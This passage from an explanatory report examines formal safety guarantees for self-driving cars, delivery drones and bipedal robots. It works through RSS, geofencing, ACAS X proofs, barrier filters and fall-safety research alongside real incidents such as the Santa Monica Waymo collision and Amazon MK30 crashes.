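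This reply is right about responsibility for the crash, but it doesn't make pointless braking acceptable. A human driver who braked like that would deserve some of the blame. On the other hand, the logical argument proves less than it seems to, because in this logic an agent brings about a crash only if the crash follows from her action no matter what everyone else does. Repeated braking rarely makes a crash certain, so a rule against making crashes more likely would need probabilities.

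Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a related case in their paper on RSS. A car is following another on a motorway at 30 metres per second, and the car in front hides a stationary vehicle further ahead. To be safe whatever might be hidden there, the follower would need about 45 metres, even if it could brake at 10 metres per second squared. Motorway drivers often keep much less. RSS therefore lets the follower assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of her. If she isn't, and swerves at the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is then unclear, because the driver who broke the rules wasn't in the crash.

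Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found problems in the wording of the rules. If drivers may only be given right of way and never take it, everyone could obey by waiting forever. They had to add a duty on the drivers as a group to let somebody go. They left out the rules about limited visibility and avoidable crashes, which they considered too vague to formalise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically, but their definition for limited visibility depends heavily on what counts as unreasonable behaviour by someone the car can't see.

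### Traffic law as formulas

Much of what drivers expect of each other comes from traffic law, so engineers have tried to translate the law directly into formal rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates the German rules on dual carriageways into linear temporal logic. Each rule has the form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", and any exceptions go into the premise.

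German law forbids overtaking on the right, and the courts count simply passing another vehicle as overtaking. Slightly simplified, the rule in this form is

G ((right ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬town ∧ ¬slip) ⇒ ¬passing)

where ¬ means "not". "Right" is true when the car is in a lane to the right of another vehicle, and "passing" when it is moving past that vehicle. The other three terms are the exceptions. They stand for dense traffic, a road in a built-up area that isn't a motorway, and a lane for joining or leaving the carriageway.

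A computer can easily check this formula once someone has defined its terms. The law sets no threshold for dense traffic, so Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense when at least a certain number of vehicles are within a certain distance, and they have to choose both numbers. The law also requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster. The courts have settled on a difference of 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because they found no other. These choices are much like choosing b_max, except that the courts have already made some of them.

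The researchers also ran their formulas on a public dataset of recorded traffic to see how closely human drivers follow the rules, and found errors in some of their own definitions. This is a good reason to check formulas against real driving before putting them in a car. If most ordinary drivers break a formalised rule, either the formula is wrong or people ignore the law. In both cases, a self-driving car shouldn't assume that other drivers will follow the rule.

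Merging causes trouble even for a perfect translation of the German rules, because they contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers should let each other in alternately, which is called a zip merge. The law doesn't make the zip merge an exception to the right of way, so a driver in the continuing lane is both required to yield and not required to. If she refuses, the other driver may not force his way in, and if they collide, they often share the blame.

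No controller can satisfy two contradictory formulas, so engineers rank them. The rulebook that Dalrymple and colleagues want for self-driving cars is such a ranking. In the simplest version, the car generates several possible paths and chooses the one that breaks the highest rule least. It considers the next rule only if paths tie.

Suppose a broken-down van is blocking the lane, and cars may not cross the solid line beside it. If the rules, in order of priority, are "don't hit anyone", "don't cross the line" and "make progress", the car will wait behind the van until somebody tows it away. If making progress ranks above not crossing the line, the car will cross as soon as the road is clear. People have to supply the ranking, and a strict one can have odd results, since the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any number of breaches of lower ones. In their earlier work, Haydon and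 colleagues mention that rankings can also let safety degrade gradually when the car can't keep all of its rules.

### A hidden child

Standards bodies have so far agreed more on which assumptions to make than on their values. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. For a range of common driving situations, it sets out what a safety model must take into account about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It doesn't fix the numbers, so two manufacturers could use very different values of b_max and both comply.

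The choice of numbers mattered in practice on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, also opened an inquiry. Waymo was already under federal investigation because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

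Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The figure for the human driver comes from a model, so its accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

If the car was braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needed less than half a metre more to stop from 6 miles per hour. It would probably have stopped in time if it had been travelling at about 16 miles per hour instead of 17. That calculation is made in hindsight for one child who ran out at one moment, but a guarantee has to cover any child behind any parked vehicle, including one who appears at the worst possible time.

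Suppose that the car passes the parked vehicles with 1.5 metres to spare. It detects a child as soon as she comes out, starts braking 0.2 seconds later and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A child running at 3 metres per second is in front of the car half a second after she appears. That leaves 0.3 seconds for braking, which is enough to stop from 2.4 metres per second, or just over 5 miles per hour. If the car takes half a second to respond, it cannot guarantee a stop at any speed. Even with the 0.2-second response, a car travelling at 17 miles per hour would have to pass the parked vehicles at a distance of about 3.5 metres to guarantee a stop, and few streets are wide enough for that.

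If the engineer assumes that children only walk, at 1.5 metres per second, the guaranteed speed rises to about 14 miles per hour. As with the parcel robot, the result depends mostly on how fast the engineer assumes a child can run.

Waymo has its own methods, but the collision can also be assessed under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case. When the car can see a pedestrian, they calculate how far she could move. With a half-second delay and an acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, somebody standing still in a residential street needs a margin of 50 centimetres. For somebody running at 10 km/h, they give about 15 metres, although putting the same values into their formula gives only about 5.

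The paper argues that normal driving would be impossible if a car had to assume the worst about a child hidden behind a parked car. It therefore defines certain situations as unreasonable and lets the car ignore them, including one where a hidden road user moves faster than a set limit. It also explicitly allows the car to assume that a hidden pedestrian won't cut in front of it. The limits may depend on the place and on who has priority there, as pedestrians do on a typical residential street.

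Under the guarantee, the car's responsibility for the Santa Monica collision therefore depends on the limits set for that street. If they let the car assume that nobody would run out, it obeyed the rules and wasn't responsible. If they allowed for running children, it was going too fast. The choice of limits would change neither the correctness of the proof nor the child's injuries.

Haydon and colleagues defend RSS's assumptions about pedestrians as mild common sense, enforced by society and the law. Their example is that people don't jump onto motorways. That seems reasonable for a motorway, but it is fairly ordinary for a child to run into the road outside a school in the morning, and the law won't deter her. RSS is supposed to reflect what people expect of a careful driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that a driver who says "but I couldn't see him"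 is often told he should have been more careful. Many parents would probably say the same to a driver who passed double-parked cars by a school at 17 miles per hour.

### How to choose the numbers

Part of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure, such as how hard drivers brake and how fast children come out from between parked vehicles near schools. Averages wouldn't be much use, because guarantees fail in the extreme cases. A regulator would need an estimate of how often children move faster than the assumed limit, and could check it against data from the fleet's own monitors.

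Crash investigators could publish how long the person was visible before the impact and how far away the car was when that person came into view. The speeds at the start and end of braking don't determine either figure. With both figures, engineers could work out which combinations of speed, clearance and response time would have prevented the collision, and whether a proposed limit would have covered the collision.

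Measurement won't determine how much delay people should accept in return for protection. Driving 200 metres past parked vehicles takes about 26 seconds at 17 miles per hour and 83 seconds at 2.4 metres per second (about 5.4 miles per hour). Most people would probably accept the extra minute outside a school at drop-off time, but few would accept it on every street with parked cars. This is a good reason to vary the limits by place and time of day, which the definitions in RSS could accommodate. It is also a reason for a public authority to set them, because a manufacturer that chooses its own limits also chooses which collisions count as somebody else's fault.

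## How drones can be kept in permitted airspace and fail safely

A drone may not have a usable fallback state when something fails. A self-driving car can usually stop, and a stationary car rarely hurts anyone. Some drones can hover, but only while the motors, sensors and battery keep working. If the motors stop, the drone falls on whatever is underneath.

In most other ways, drones suit formal methods better than ground robots do. Their motion follows equations that engineers have used for decades, and aviation authorities publish airspace boundaries as numbers. A drone flying at 60 metres has no pedestrians around it, so it doesn't have to interpret glances or gestures, and its engineer doesn't have to make assumptions about how fast children run.

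These advantages shrink in bad weather and near the ground. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes a simulated drone that passed its test in a wind of 23 miles per hour but blew into a lake at 30. A drone can also lose its radio link, so its fallback has to work without the operator, using only what is on board. Delivery drones also have to descend near homes. Amazon's MK30 releases parcels from about 13 feet (4 metres), according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. At that height, it is among cables, sheds and customers.

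### Three specifications

A drone's main duties are to stay in its permitted volume of air, keep away from other aircraft, and come down without hurting anyone if something breaks. In temporal logic, they might look like this:

- Containment: G (inside the volume)
- Separation: G ¬(horizontal distance < 500 feet ∧ vertical distance < 100 feet)
- Controlled descent: G (failure ⇒ F[0, 60] landed) ∧ G (hits a person ⇒ energy ≤ 34 joules)

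The distances are the usual definition of a near mid-air collision between large aircraft, and two small drones could reasonably use smaller ones. The 60-second deadline is invented. The energy limit comes from US rules on flying over people. Controlled descent needs both the deadline and the energy limit, because a drone that fell out of the air would easily meet the deadline.

### The last moment to turn back

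Many drones have a geofence, which is software that holds a map of forbidden areas. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) explains that existing methods draw a shape around each area and compare it with the drone's current location. To guarantee that the drone stays out, the software must also work out how much room the drone needs to turn, because a drone that reaches the boundary at 20 metres per second can't avoid crossing it.

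Suppose that a winged drone is flying straight at the boundary with an airspeed v of 20 metres per second, and that it can bank at an angle φ of 30 degrees. The radius of its turn is

r = v²/(g·tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to 71 metres, so in still air the drone has to start turning at least 71 metres from the boundary.

Now suppose that a wind w of 10 metres per second is blowing towards the boundary. After a quarter turn the drone is pointing along the boundary, but it is still drifting towards it. It has to keep turning until its own speed away from the boundary cancels the wind, which happens at the angle θ where cos θ = −w/v. Here that is 120 degrees. By then it has moved towards the boundary by

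r·sin θ + w·r·θ/v

with θ in radians, or 135 metres. If the drone takes half a second to respond, it covers another 15 metres at its ground speed of 30 metres per second. With 5 metres for errors in its position, it must begin to turn 155 metres from the boundary, compared with 86 metres in still air.

If the wind is faster than the drone, no angle θ satisfies the equation, and turning earlier can't guarantee that the drone stays inside. The engineer therefore has to assume a maximum wind speed, as she assumed a maximum speed V for pedestrians. A drone can at least measure the wind and land before it gets too strong.

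If the turn fails, for instance because a control surface has jammed, the remaining option is to shut down the motors early enough for the drone to fall inside the volume. Without drag, a drone falling from 60 metres takes 3.5 seconds to reach the ground and travels 105 metres horizontally in that time. With the same allowances for response and position, the shutdown has to begin 125 metres from the boundary. The drone reaches that point one second after it should have started turning at 155 metres, so its software has about a second to detect that the turn isn't working. A parachute makes this harder, because at a descent rate of 5 metres per second the drone spends 12 seconds in the air and drifts 120 metres downwind.

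The calculation that checks whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace needs its own proof, because rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make a program misjudge whether a point is inside a polygon, even when the point is far from the edges. In 2019, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that their program for this calculation handles such errors correctly.

Even a proof that a drone will stay inside its boundary doesn't help if somebody puts the boundary in the wrong place. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the flight area was misaligned by 59 feet and the pilot hadn't updated the geofence before take-off.

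### Keeping away from other aircraft

The best-known proof about keeping aircraft apart concerns ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues verified its vertical advisories in 2015. In their model, the pilot follows the advisories after a reaction delay, and the other aircraft flies at constant velocity.

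*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks part of the proof, gives the theorem as

(init ∧ L⁻¹) ⇒ [((advisory; ?L⁻¹ ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

L⁻¹ is true when an advisory will keep the aircraft safe without any further advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L⁻¹, or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then accelerates (acc) and both aircraft move (motion). The star means the rounds can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe situation and the system only issues advisories that pass the test.

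As an example of what L⁻¹ has to contain, suppose two aircraft are level at the same height and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of g, the aircraft needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advisory is safe only if it comes at least that long before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. An advisory given just 10.6 seconds ahead is too late if the pilot takes eight seconds to react.

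The theorem identifies safe advisories, but the real system doesn't test for L⁻¹. It takes its advisories from large tables, which the designers computed by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Jeannin and colleagues compared the tables of the time with their safe regions and found advisories that don't meet the theorem's conditions. Some of these conflicts matter less than they appear to, since a later advisory can still rescue an aircraft from a poor first one, so the researchers also worked out when that is possible. Testing might have missed many of these cases, so this is good evidence that a proof can be useful even when the finished system doesn't meet its conditions.

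Assuming that an intruding aircraft will hold a constant velocity is optimistic. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. It identifies conditions under which the other aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

Larger drones have their own version, ACAS Xu, which also uses tables. Researchers proposed replacing the tables with neural networks that need only about 3 megabytes of memory, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that there was no proof that the networks prevent every collision. In 2022, Bak and Tran found collisions in an early prototype, even though they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

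ACAS sXu is the version of ACAS X for small drones. According to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022), it finds nearby aircraft by radar or a shared data link, estimates their position and speed, and can guide the drone without a pilot. It has had an industry performance standard since December 2022, and *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) studies a prototype. But no one seems to have published a proof for it comparable to the one for ACAS X.

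Aircraft have less room for these manoeuvres when flying low. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's older collision-avoidance system issued no instruction to climb or descend because the jet was too low. The NTSB thought that newer versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. A delivery drone flies low throughout its trip, and if it descends to avoid an aircraft, it may collide with something else.

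This happened in an Amazon test in Oregon in February 2025. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above an MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended as intended, but hit the cart. It then took off again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Engineers could have proved separation alone and still allowed this descent, so they need to prove separation and controlled descent together.

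### How far a drone can fall

The energy limit in the descent specification comes from the FAA's 2021 change to its small-drone rules. One category of drone may fly over people if it can't injure them more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. Another category has a limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), with tighter restrictions on flying over crowds.

Without drag, a 1-kilogram drone gains 9.8 joules for every metre it falls. It passes the lower limit after 1.5 metres and the higher one after about 3.5 metres, at a speed of 8.2 metres per second. The limits are based on injury rather than the drone's total energy, so a drone that bends or breaks on impact may be allowed to fall a little further. But a 60-metre fall could give the drone up to 590 joules.

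So above about 3.5 metres, switching off the motors can't be this drone's fallback state if someone might be underneath. The specification has to require that the drone have enough working motors to land after a failure, carry a parachute, or fly only where nobody is below.

A parachute that slows the drone to 5 metres per second leaves it with 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, which meets both limits. But in a wind of 10 metres per second, the drone also moves sideways at close to that speed, and the total rises to about 62 joules. Parachutes also take time to open. After one second of free fall, the drone has dropped 4.9 metres and already has 48 joules. A fall from above about 3.5 metres is therefore unsafe unless the drone starts high enough for its parachute to slow it in time.

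The MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kilograms) empty, which is too heavy for the small-drone rules. Their impact limits therefore don't apply to it, but it would exceed the higher limit after falling 10 centimetres. A drone this heavy needs either enough lift to keep flying after a failure or clear ground below it.

The ground below a descending drone has to stay clear until it lands. A drone descending from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds to land, and a child running at 3 metres per second can cover 90 metres in that time. Few gardens have that much empty space around them, so the drone has to keep checking the ground as it descends and be able to stop or move aside until the last few metres.

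A drone's fallback state is a clear patch of ground that it can reach with whatever still works. Engineers need to prove that such a patch exists at every moment of the flight, whichever single component fails next. They can do this for motors and batteries with fairly standard methods. They can't prove that nobody will walk onto the patch, so they have to assume it will stay clear and use a sensor to check that assumption.

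### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the arrangement of monitor, filter and fallback run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM International has a standard for its use in aircraft, F3269. A manufacturer that follows the standard has to show that the monitor acts early enough and that the fallback works. A proof is one way to show this.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a related filter that flew on the VISTA F-16, an experimental US Air Force jet. It uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter changes the pilot's or computer's command as little as it can while ensuring that

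dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a boundary and α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 200 metres away may approach at up to 20 metres per second, but one 50 metres away may approach at only 5. It can fly alongside the boundary as fast as it likes. The filter therefore intervenes gradually, whereas a simple switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely.

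This is encouraging evidence that run-time assurance works in the air, but the jet has a pilot on board as a last resort. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans a similar test of a neural-network controller, in which a safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and stays ready to take control at any time. A delivery drone has at most a remote operator, who may have lost the link.

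Monitors also depend on their sensors. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones on a test flight shut off their motors more than 200 feet up because their software wrongly registered that they were on the ground. The NTSB blamed one of the crashes on a wrong altitude reading after a software update, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had removed the metal switches that confirmed a landing by touch on earlier models. In 2019, an experimental air taxi made by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed in much the same way. NTSB investigators found that vibration had triggered its ground sensor in flight.

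The rule "the motors never stop unless the drone is on the ground" is easy to write and probably easy to verify in software. Both aircraft would have passed such a check under a model in which the sensor is always correct. A second sensor of a different kind would have helped more than a better proof.

The monitor should also keep working when the main controller fails. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes monitors that check whether German research drones stay within limits on altitude, speed and location. The paper notes that these monitors shared hardware with the flight controls. A single computer fault could therefore disable both.

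### A crane and two cables

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Both were badly damaged and their batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, they finished that morning's scan at about 6:58, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49.

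None of the three specifications, as written above, would have prevented this. The available flight data put the first drone at about its planned height of 200 feet just before the collision, and a requirement to avoid other aircraft doesn't cover a crane. Controlled descent begins only after something has gone wrong. Containment would have worked if the permitted volume had excluded the crane, but the map was nearly three hours old. An engineer relying on it had to assume that nobody would put up anything tall between the morning scan and the one around midday, which seems a poor assumption near a building site.

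A monitor could have checked that assumption, either with a sensor that detects cranes or with a rule that closes a route as soon as a drone on it stops transmitting. The second drone hit the crane while the operator was still examining the damage from the first, so closing the route might have saved the second drone if there was time to divert.

Cables have caused similar trouble. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 caught a propeller in an overhead internet cable as it left a customer's garden. Its motors shut down and it made a controlled descent, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. A year later, in Huntington Woods, Michigan, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing, lost a propeller, wobbled out of control and landed on a neighbour's garage, as Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone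 strikes Michigan home garage* reports. Nobody was injured, and the FAA opened investigations into both incidents.

Controlled descent wouldn't have prevented either strike, but the Michigan drone needed it afterwards. A proof that the MK30 can land with one propeller missing might not have been enough, because the FAA's preliminary report says the drone also became entangled in power lines, and most models of motor failure don't cover a drone caught on a cable. Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that some places aren't mapped well enough, and suggested better detection on the drone itself. His suggestion seems right, since nobody is likely to map every cable in every garden.

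### What regulators ask for

Most commercial drones in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025 and was legally required to issue the final version by 7 December 2026. A few days before that deadline, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final version had been under White House review since July. A transport department official had said that it would be very close to the public proposal.

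The proposal sets performance standards and leaves most of the methods to industry. It doesn't require a formal proof, although a manufacturer could presumably use one to support its claim to meet a standard.

The proposed right-of-way rules would affect what engineers can assume when proving that a drone will stay clear of other aircraft. Drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft, except those that are broadcasting their position, using an airport or heliport, or flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). Elsewhere, an engineer could assume that a pilot who isn't broadcasting will give way. This would make the proof easier without making a collision much less likely, because the pilot may not be able to see a small drone in time and the drone may have no way of detecting the aircraft.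 Commenters objected to the proposed priority, and the FAA reopened its consultation on it in January 2026.

European regulators base safety requirements on the risk of each operation. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), an operator estimates the danger to people on the ground using the drone's size, speed and the number of people below. The operator also estimates the danger to other aircraft based on the airspace the drone uses. These estimates determine how reliable the safety measures must be and how strong the evidence for them must be. At the lower levels, the operator's own declaration may be enough, but the highest levels require checks by an independent party.

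SORA has a separate requirement for containment, including a ground buffer for drones that leave their planned volume. The stricter form of this requirement has been less than one departure from the volume per 10,000 flight hours. A formal proof could support part of an operator's claim to meet that limit, such as the distance the drone needs to turn, but the operator would still need data on how often motors fail and how strong the wind gets. SORA accepts formal proof as evidence but does not require it. Similarly, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to aviation software standards, lets makers of airborne software use formal proof in place of some of their tests.

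## Why bipedal robots need guarantees about falls and bystanders

On most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power to the motors. A delivery robot on wheels then rolls to a halt, and a factory arm locks its brakes. But a biped falls over, because it needs its motors to stay upright. Even when it stands still, it corrects its balance many times a second, and without power its knees and ankles give way. If an attendant presses the stop button because a child has come too close, the robot may fall on the child.

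A biped's fallback state is to sit, kneel or lie down, positions it can hold without its motors. Getting into one takes power, a second or two, and a clear piece of floor. Machinery engineers use the term "category 1 stop" for a stop that brings the machine to rest before cutting the power. A biped near people needs this kind of stop whenever its motors still work.

### Where the next foot has to land

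A biped that is walking can't halt on the spot either. Engineers often model it as a weight that stays at a constant height z on top of a massless leg. The leg pushes along its own length, and the upward part of that push has to equal the robot's weight. If the weight is at position x and the foot presses on the ground at p, the rest of the push accelerates the weight horizontally by

(g/z)(x − p)

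where g is the acceleration due to gravity. So the further the weight gets from the foot, the faster it accelerates away. Writing ω for √(g/z), and x₀ and v₀ for the position and speed at the moment the foot lands, the solution is

x − p = ½(x₀ − p + v₀/ω)·e^(ωt) + ½(x₀ − p − v₀/ω)·e^(−ωt)

The part with e^(−ωt) fades away. The part with e^(ωt) grows until the robot is on the floor, unless the bracket in front of it is zero, which happens only if the foot presses at

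p = x₀ + v₀·√(z/g)

Engineers call this the capture point, because a robot that puts its foot there comes to rest above it. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid to carry heavy loads, derives it this way. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 metre per second, √(z/g) is 0.30 seconds, so the capture point is 0.30 metres ahead of the centre of mass. To stop, the robot needs power for at least one more step of about the right length.

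The robot has a little leeway because it can shift its weight from heel to toe within the sole. But if the capture point is 5 centimetres beyond the edge of the sole, that gap doubles every 0.21 seconds and reaches 40 centimetres in just over 0.6 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the foot doesn't slip. In this example the floor needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.30/0.9, or about 0.34. Dry pavement easily provides that. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the robot could stop in one step only if it were moving at about 0.3 metres per second or slower.

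The calculation also assumes that nobody touches the robot. If a 25-kilogram child runs into a stationary 35-kilogram robot at 3 metres per second and the two then move together, their shared speed is 1.25 metres per second. The collision suddenly moves the robot's capture point by 38 centimetres.

### How much energy a fall releases

If the centre of mass of that 35-kilogram robot drops from 0.9 to 0.2 metres, the fall releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 240 joules. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use, weighs roughly the same. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its height as 1.3 metres, so its centre of mass would fall a shorter distance.

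This is about seven times the 34-joule limit in the US rules for drones over people, but a bystander wouldn't normally absorb all of it. The robot would probably hit her partway through its fall, and gravity has released only about 69 joules by the time its centre of mass has dropped 20 centimetres. The robot's joints turn some of the energy into heat as they bend, and the floor takes much of the rest. Someone hit by an arm also has to stop mainly the arm rather than the robot's full 35 kilograms. Somebody caught between the robot and the floor would be much worse off, because she would absorb more of the energy and then bear the robot's weight.

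A stiff fall is particularly dangerous for anyone near the robot's head. When a rigid rod 1.6 metres long topples about its base, its top hits the ground at 6.9 metres per second, faster than a stone dropped from the same height.

### Keeping a robot in a safe set

The filter that flew on the F-16 used a control barrier function, and researchers have applied the same idea to legged robots. The filter keeps dh/dt ≥ −α·h, where h is a measure of safety and the safe set is every state where h is zero or positive. A robot that starts in the safe set stays there, because h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative. This works only if the robot has a command that satisfies the inequality in every safe state.

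That requirement is the hard part for a biped. Suppose h is the distance from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of a zone around a person. If the robot is 10 centimetres from the zone and walking towards it at 1 metre per second, h is positive, but no command can keep the robot out because its next foot has to land 30 centimetres ahead. Measuring h from the capture point would help, because h would already be negative and the filter would have had to act earlier. The engineer would still have to add room for the feet and arms.

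### What researchers have tried on hardware

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, put a barrier filter on a G1 that walks under neural network control. They had no usable equations for the network, so they modelled the robot as a point that moves at whatever velocity the filter commands. They recorded about six minutes of walking for each of two controllers and trained a second network to predict how far the real robot strays from the model.

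The filter corrects the velocity command 100 times a second and allows for the predicted error. With a plain barrier filter, which lacks the error model, the robot either hit an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the error model, it walked past the obstacle without hitting it. The robot also walked among pedestrians outdoors while a person operated a joystick. Yang and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

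They also prove a bound on the probability that the robot leaves its safe set within a short window. For longer periods, they add the bounds for successive windows. In their simulations, each window is ten time steps, or a tenth of a second. If the bound for each window is 1%, the total reaches 100% after ten seconds and is no longer useful. A 1% bound for an hour of walking would require a bound of about one in 3.6 million for each window.

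The safe set in *SHIELD* concerns only the robot's position on the ground, with a 38-centimetre margin around its centre of mass. It doesn't cover a raised leg or a fall. The strict version of the proof also covers only one obstacle, which is a serious restriction on a busy pavement.

Some other filters account for the robot's shape. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) describes one that turned a G1 sideways to fit through a gap too narrow for it to walk through normally. An operator steered the robot around stationary obstacles for 100 seconds, and its footprint stayed in the safe set throughout. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also applies limits to the hands. Its tests on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, included balancing on one leg and tai chi movements with both hands restricted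 to a set workspace.

A robot in mid-air can't stop, so a filter has to plan for the landing. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, with 1,000 simulated attempts for each filter. A filter that only avoided unsafe states rarely let the robot complete the jump. One that also required it to reach the far side often got it across but left it liable to fall on landing. The most successful filter required the robot to reach the far side and then stay safe, and a real robot made the jump with it. A biped's emergency stop needs a specification of this form, because the robot has to reach a resting posture and remain in it.

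The barrier in *HULK* uses the capture point directly. Its h falls as the capture point moves away from the area under the feet and the predicted next footprints. In simulation, a robot trained with the barrier stayed up after one-second pushes of 130 newtons, the strongest tested, from every tested direction. A robot trained without it did so only up to 110 newtons. The finished controller completed 17 of 18 carrying and cart-moving trials on a real G1. But the barrier is used only during training, so *HULK* claims no safety guarantee for the robot in use.

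A filter on velocity commands also depends on the walking controller following them. If the robot slips or a passer-by shoves it, a learned controller may step wherever it needs to to keep the robot upright, including towards a person. The filter needs the person's position as well. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one G1 filter got its obstacle positions from an Apple headset, and another depended on the layout of the surroundings being known in advance.

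### Choosing how to fall

Since balance controllers can't prevent every fall, researchers have begun to train robots to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a G1 a network that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and hands control to a second network trained to limit the damage. In simulation, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons, compared with 3,138 when the joints merely resisted movement and 4,036 when the robot kept trying to walk. On a real G1, the peak impulse over a tenth of a second was 286 newton-seconds, 22% lower than the 367 measured when the joints merely resisted movement.

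The predictor gives about 0.41 seconds of warning before a fall, and a running child covers 1.2 metres in that time. It also misclassifies 0.06% of stable states as falls. If this rate held in ordinary walking and the errors were independent, a robot checking 50 times a second would drop to the floor about every half minute because of false alarms. The real rate is presumably far lower, since the test data came from robots that had already been disturbed, and Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they pushed the physical robot. But anyone using such a system near the public would need to measure the false-alarm rate over many hours of normal walking.

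*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that protects a falling robot rather than the people around it. Training penalizes a blow to the head or hands a thousand times as heavily as one to the shins, so the robot learns to land on its elbows and torso. This is sensible on an empty floor but could be worse for someone underneath. Rigid metal bodies absorb impacts poorly, as the paper notes, so a bystander would have to absorb the rest of the force.

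In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated G1 to protect the bystander instead. They marked an area as occupied by a person and counted a trial as safe if no part of the robot entered it, even if the robot fell. When the robot only had to walk, it stayed out of the area in 99.95% of 4,096 trials. When the simulator also pushed it, it stayed out in 85.45%, compared with 21.53% for a robot with no filter.

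A much simpler barrier filter, which only restricts the walking velocity, succeeded in 84.52% of trials under the same pushes. Learning to fall away from the person therefore prevented only about 38 more intrusions in 4,096 trials, so most of the protection came from keeping a distance beforehand. But in the trials where every method failed, the trained robot entered the protected area by an average of 15 centimetres, compared with 25 without a filter.

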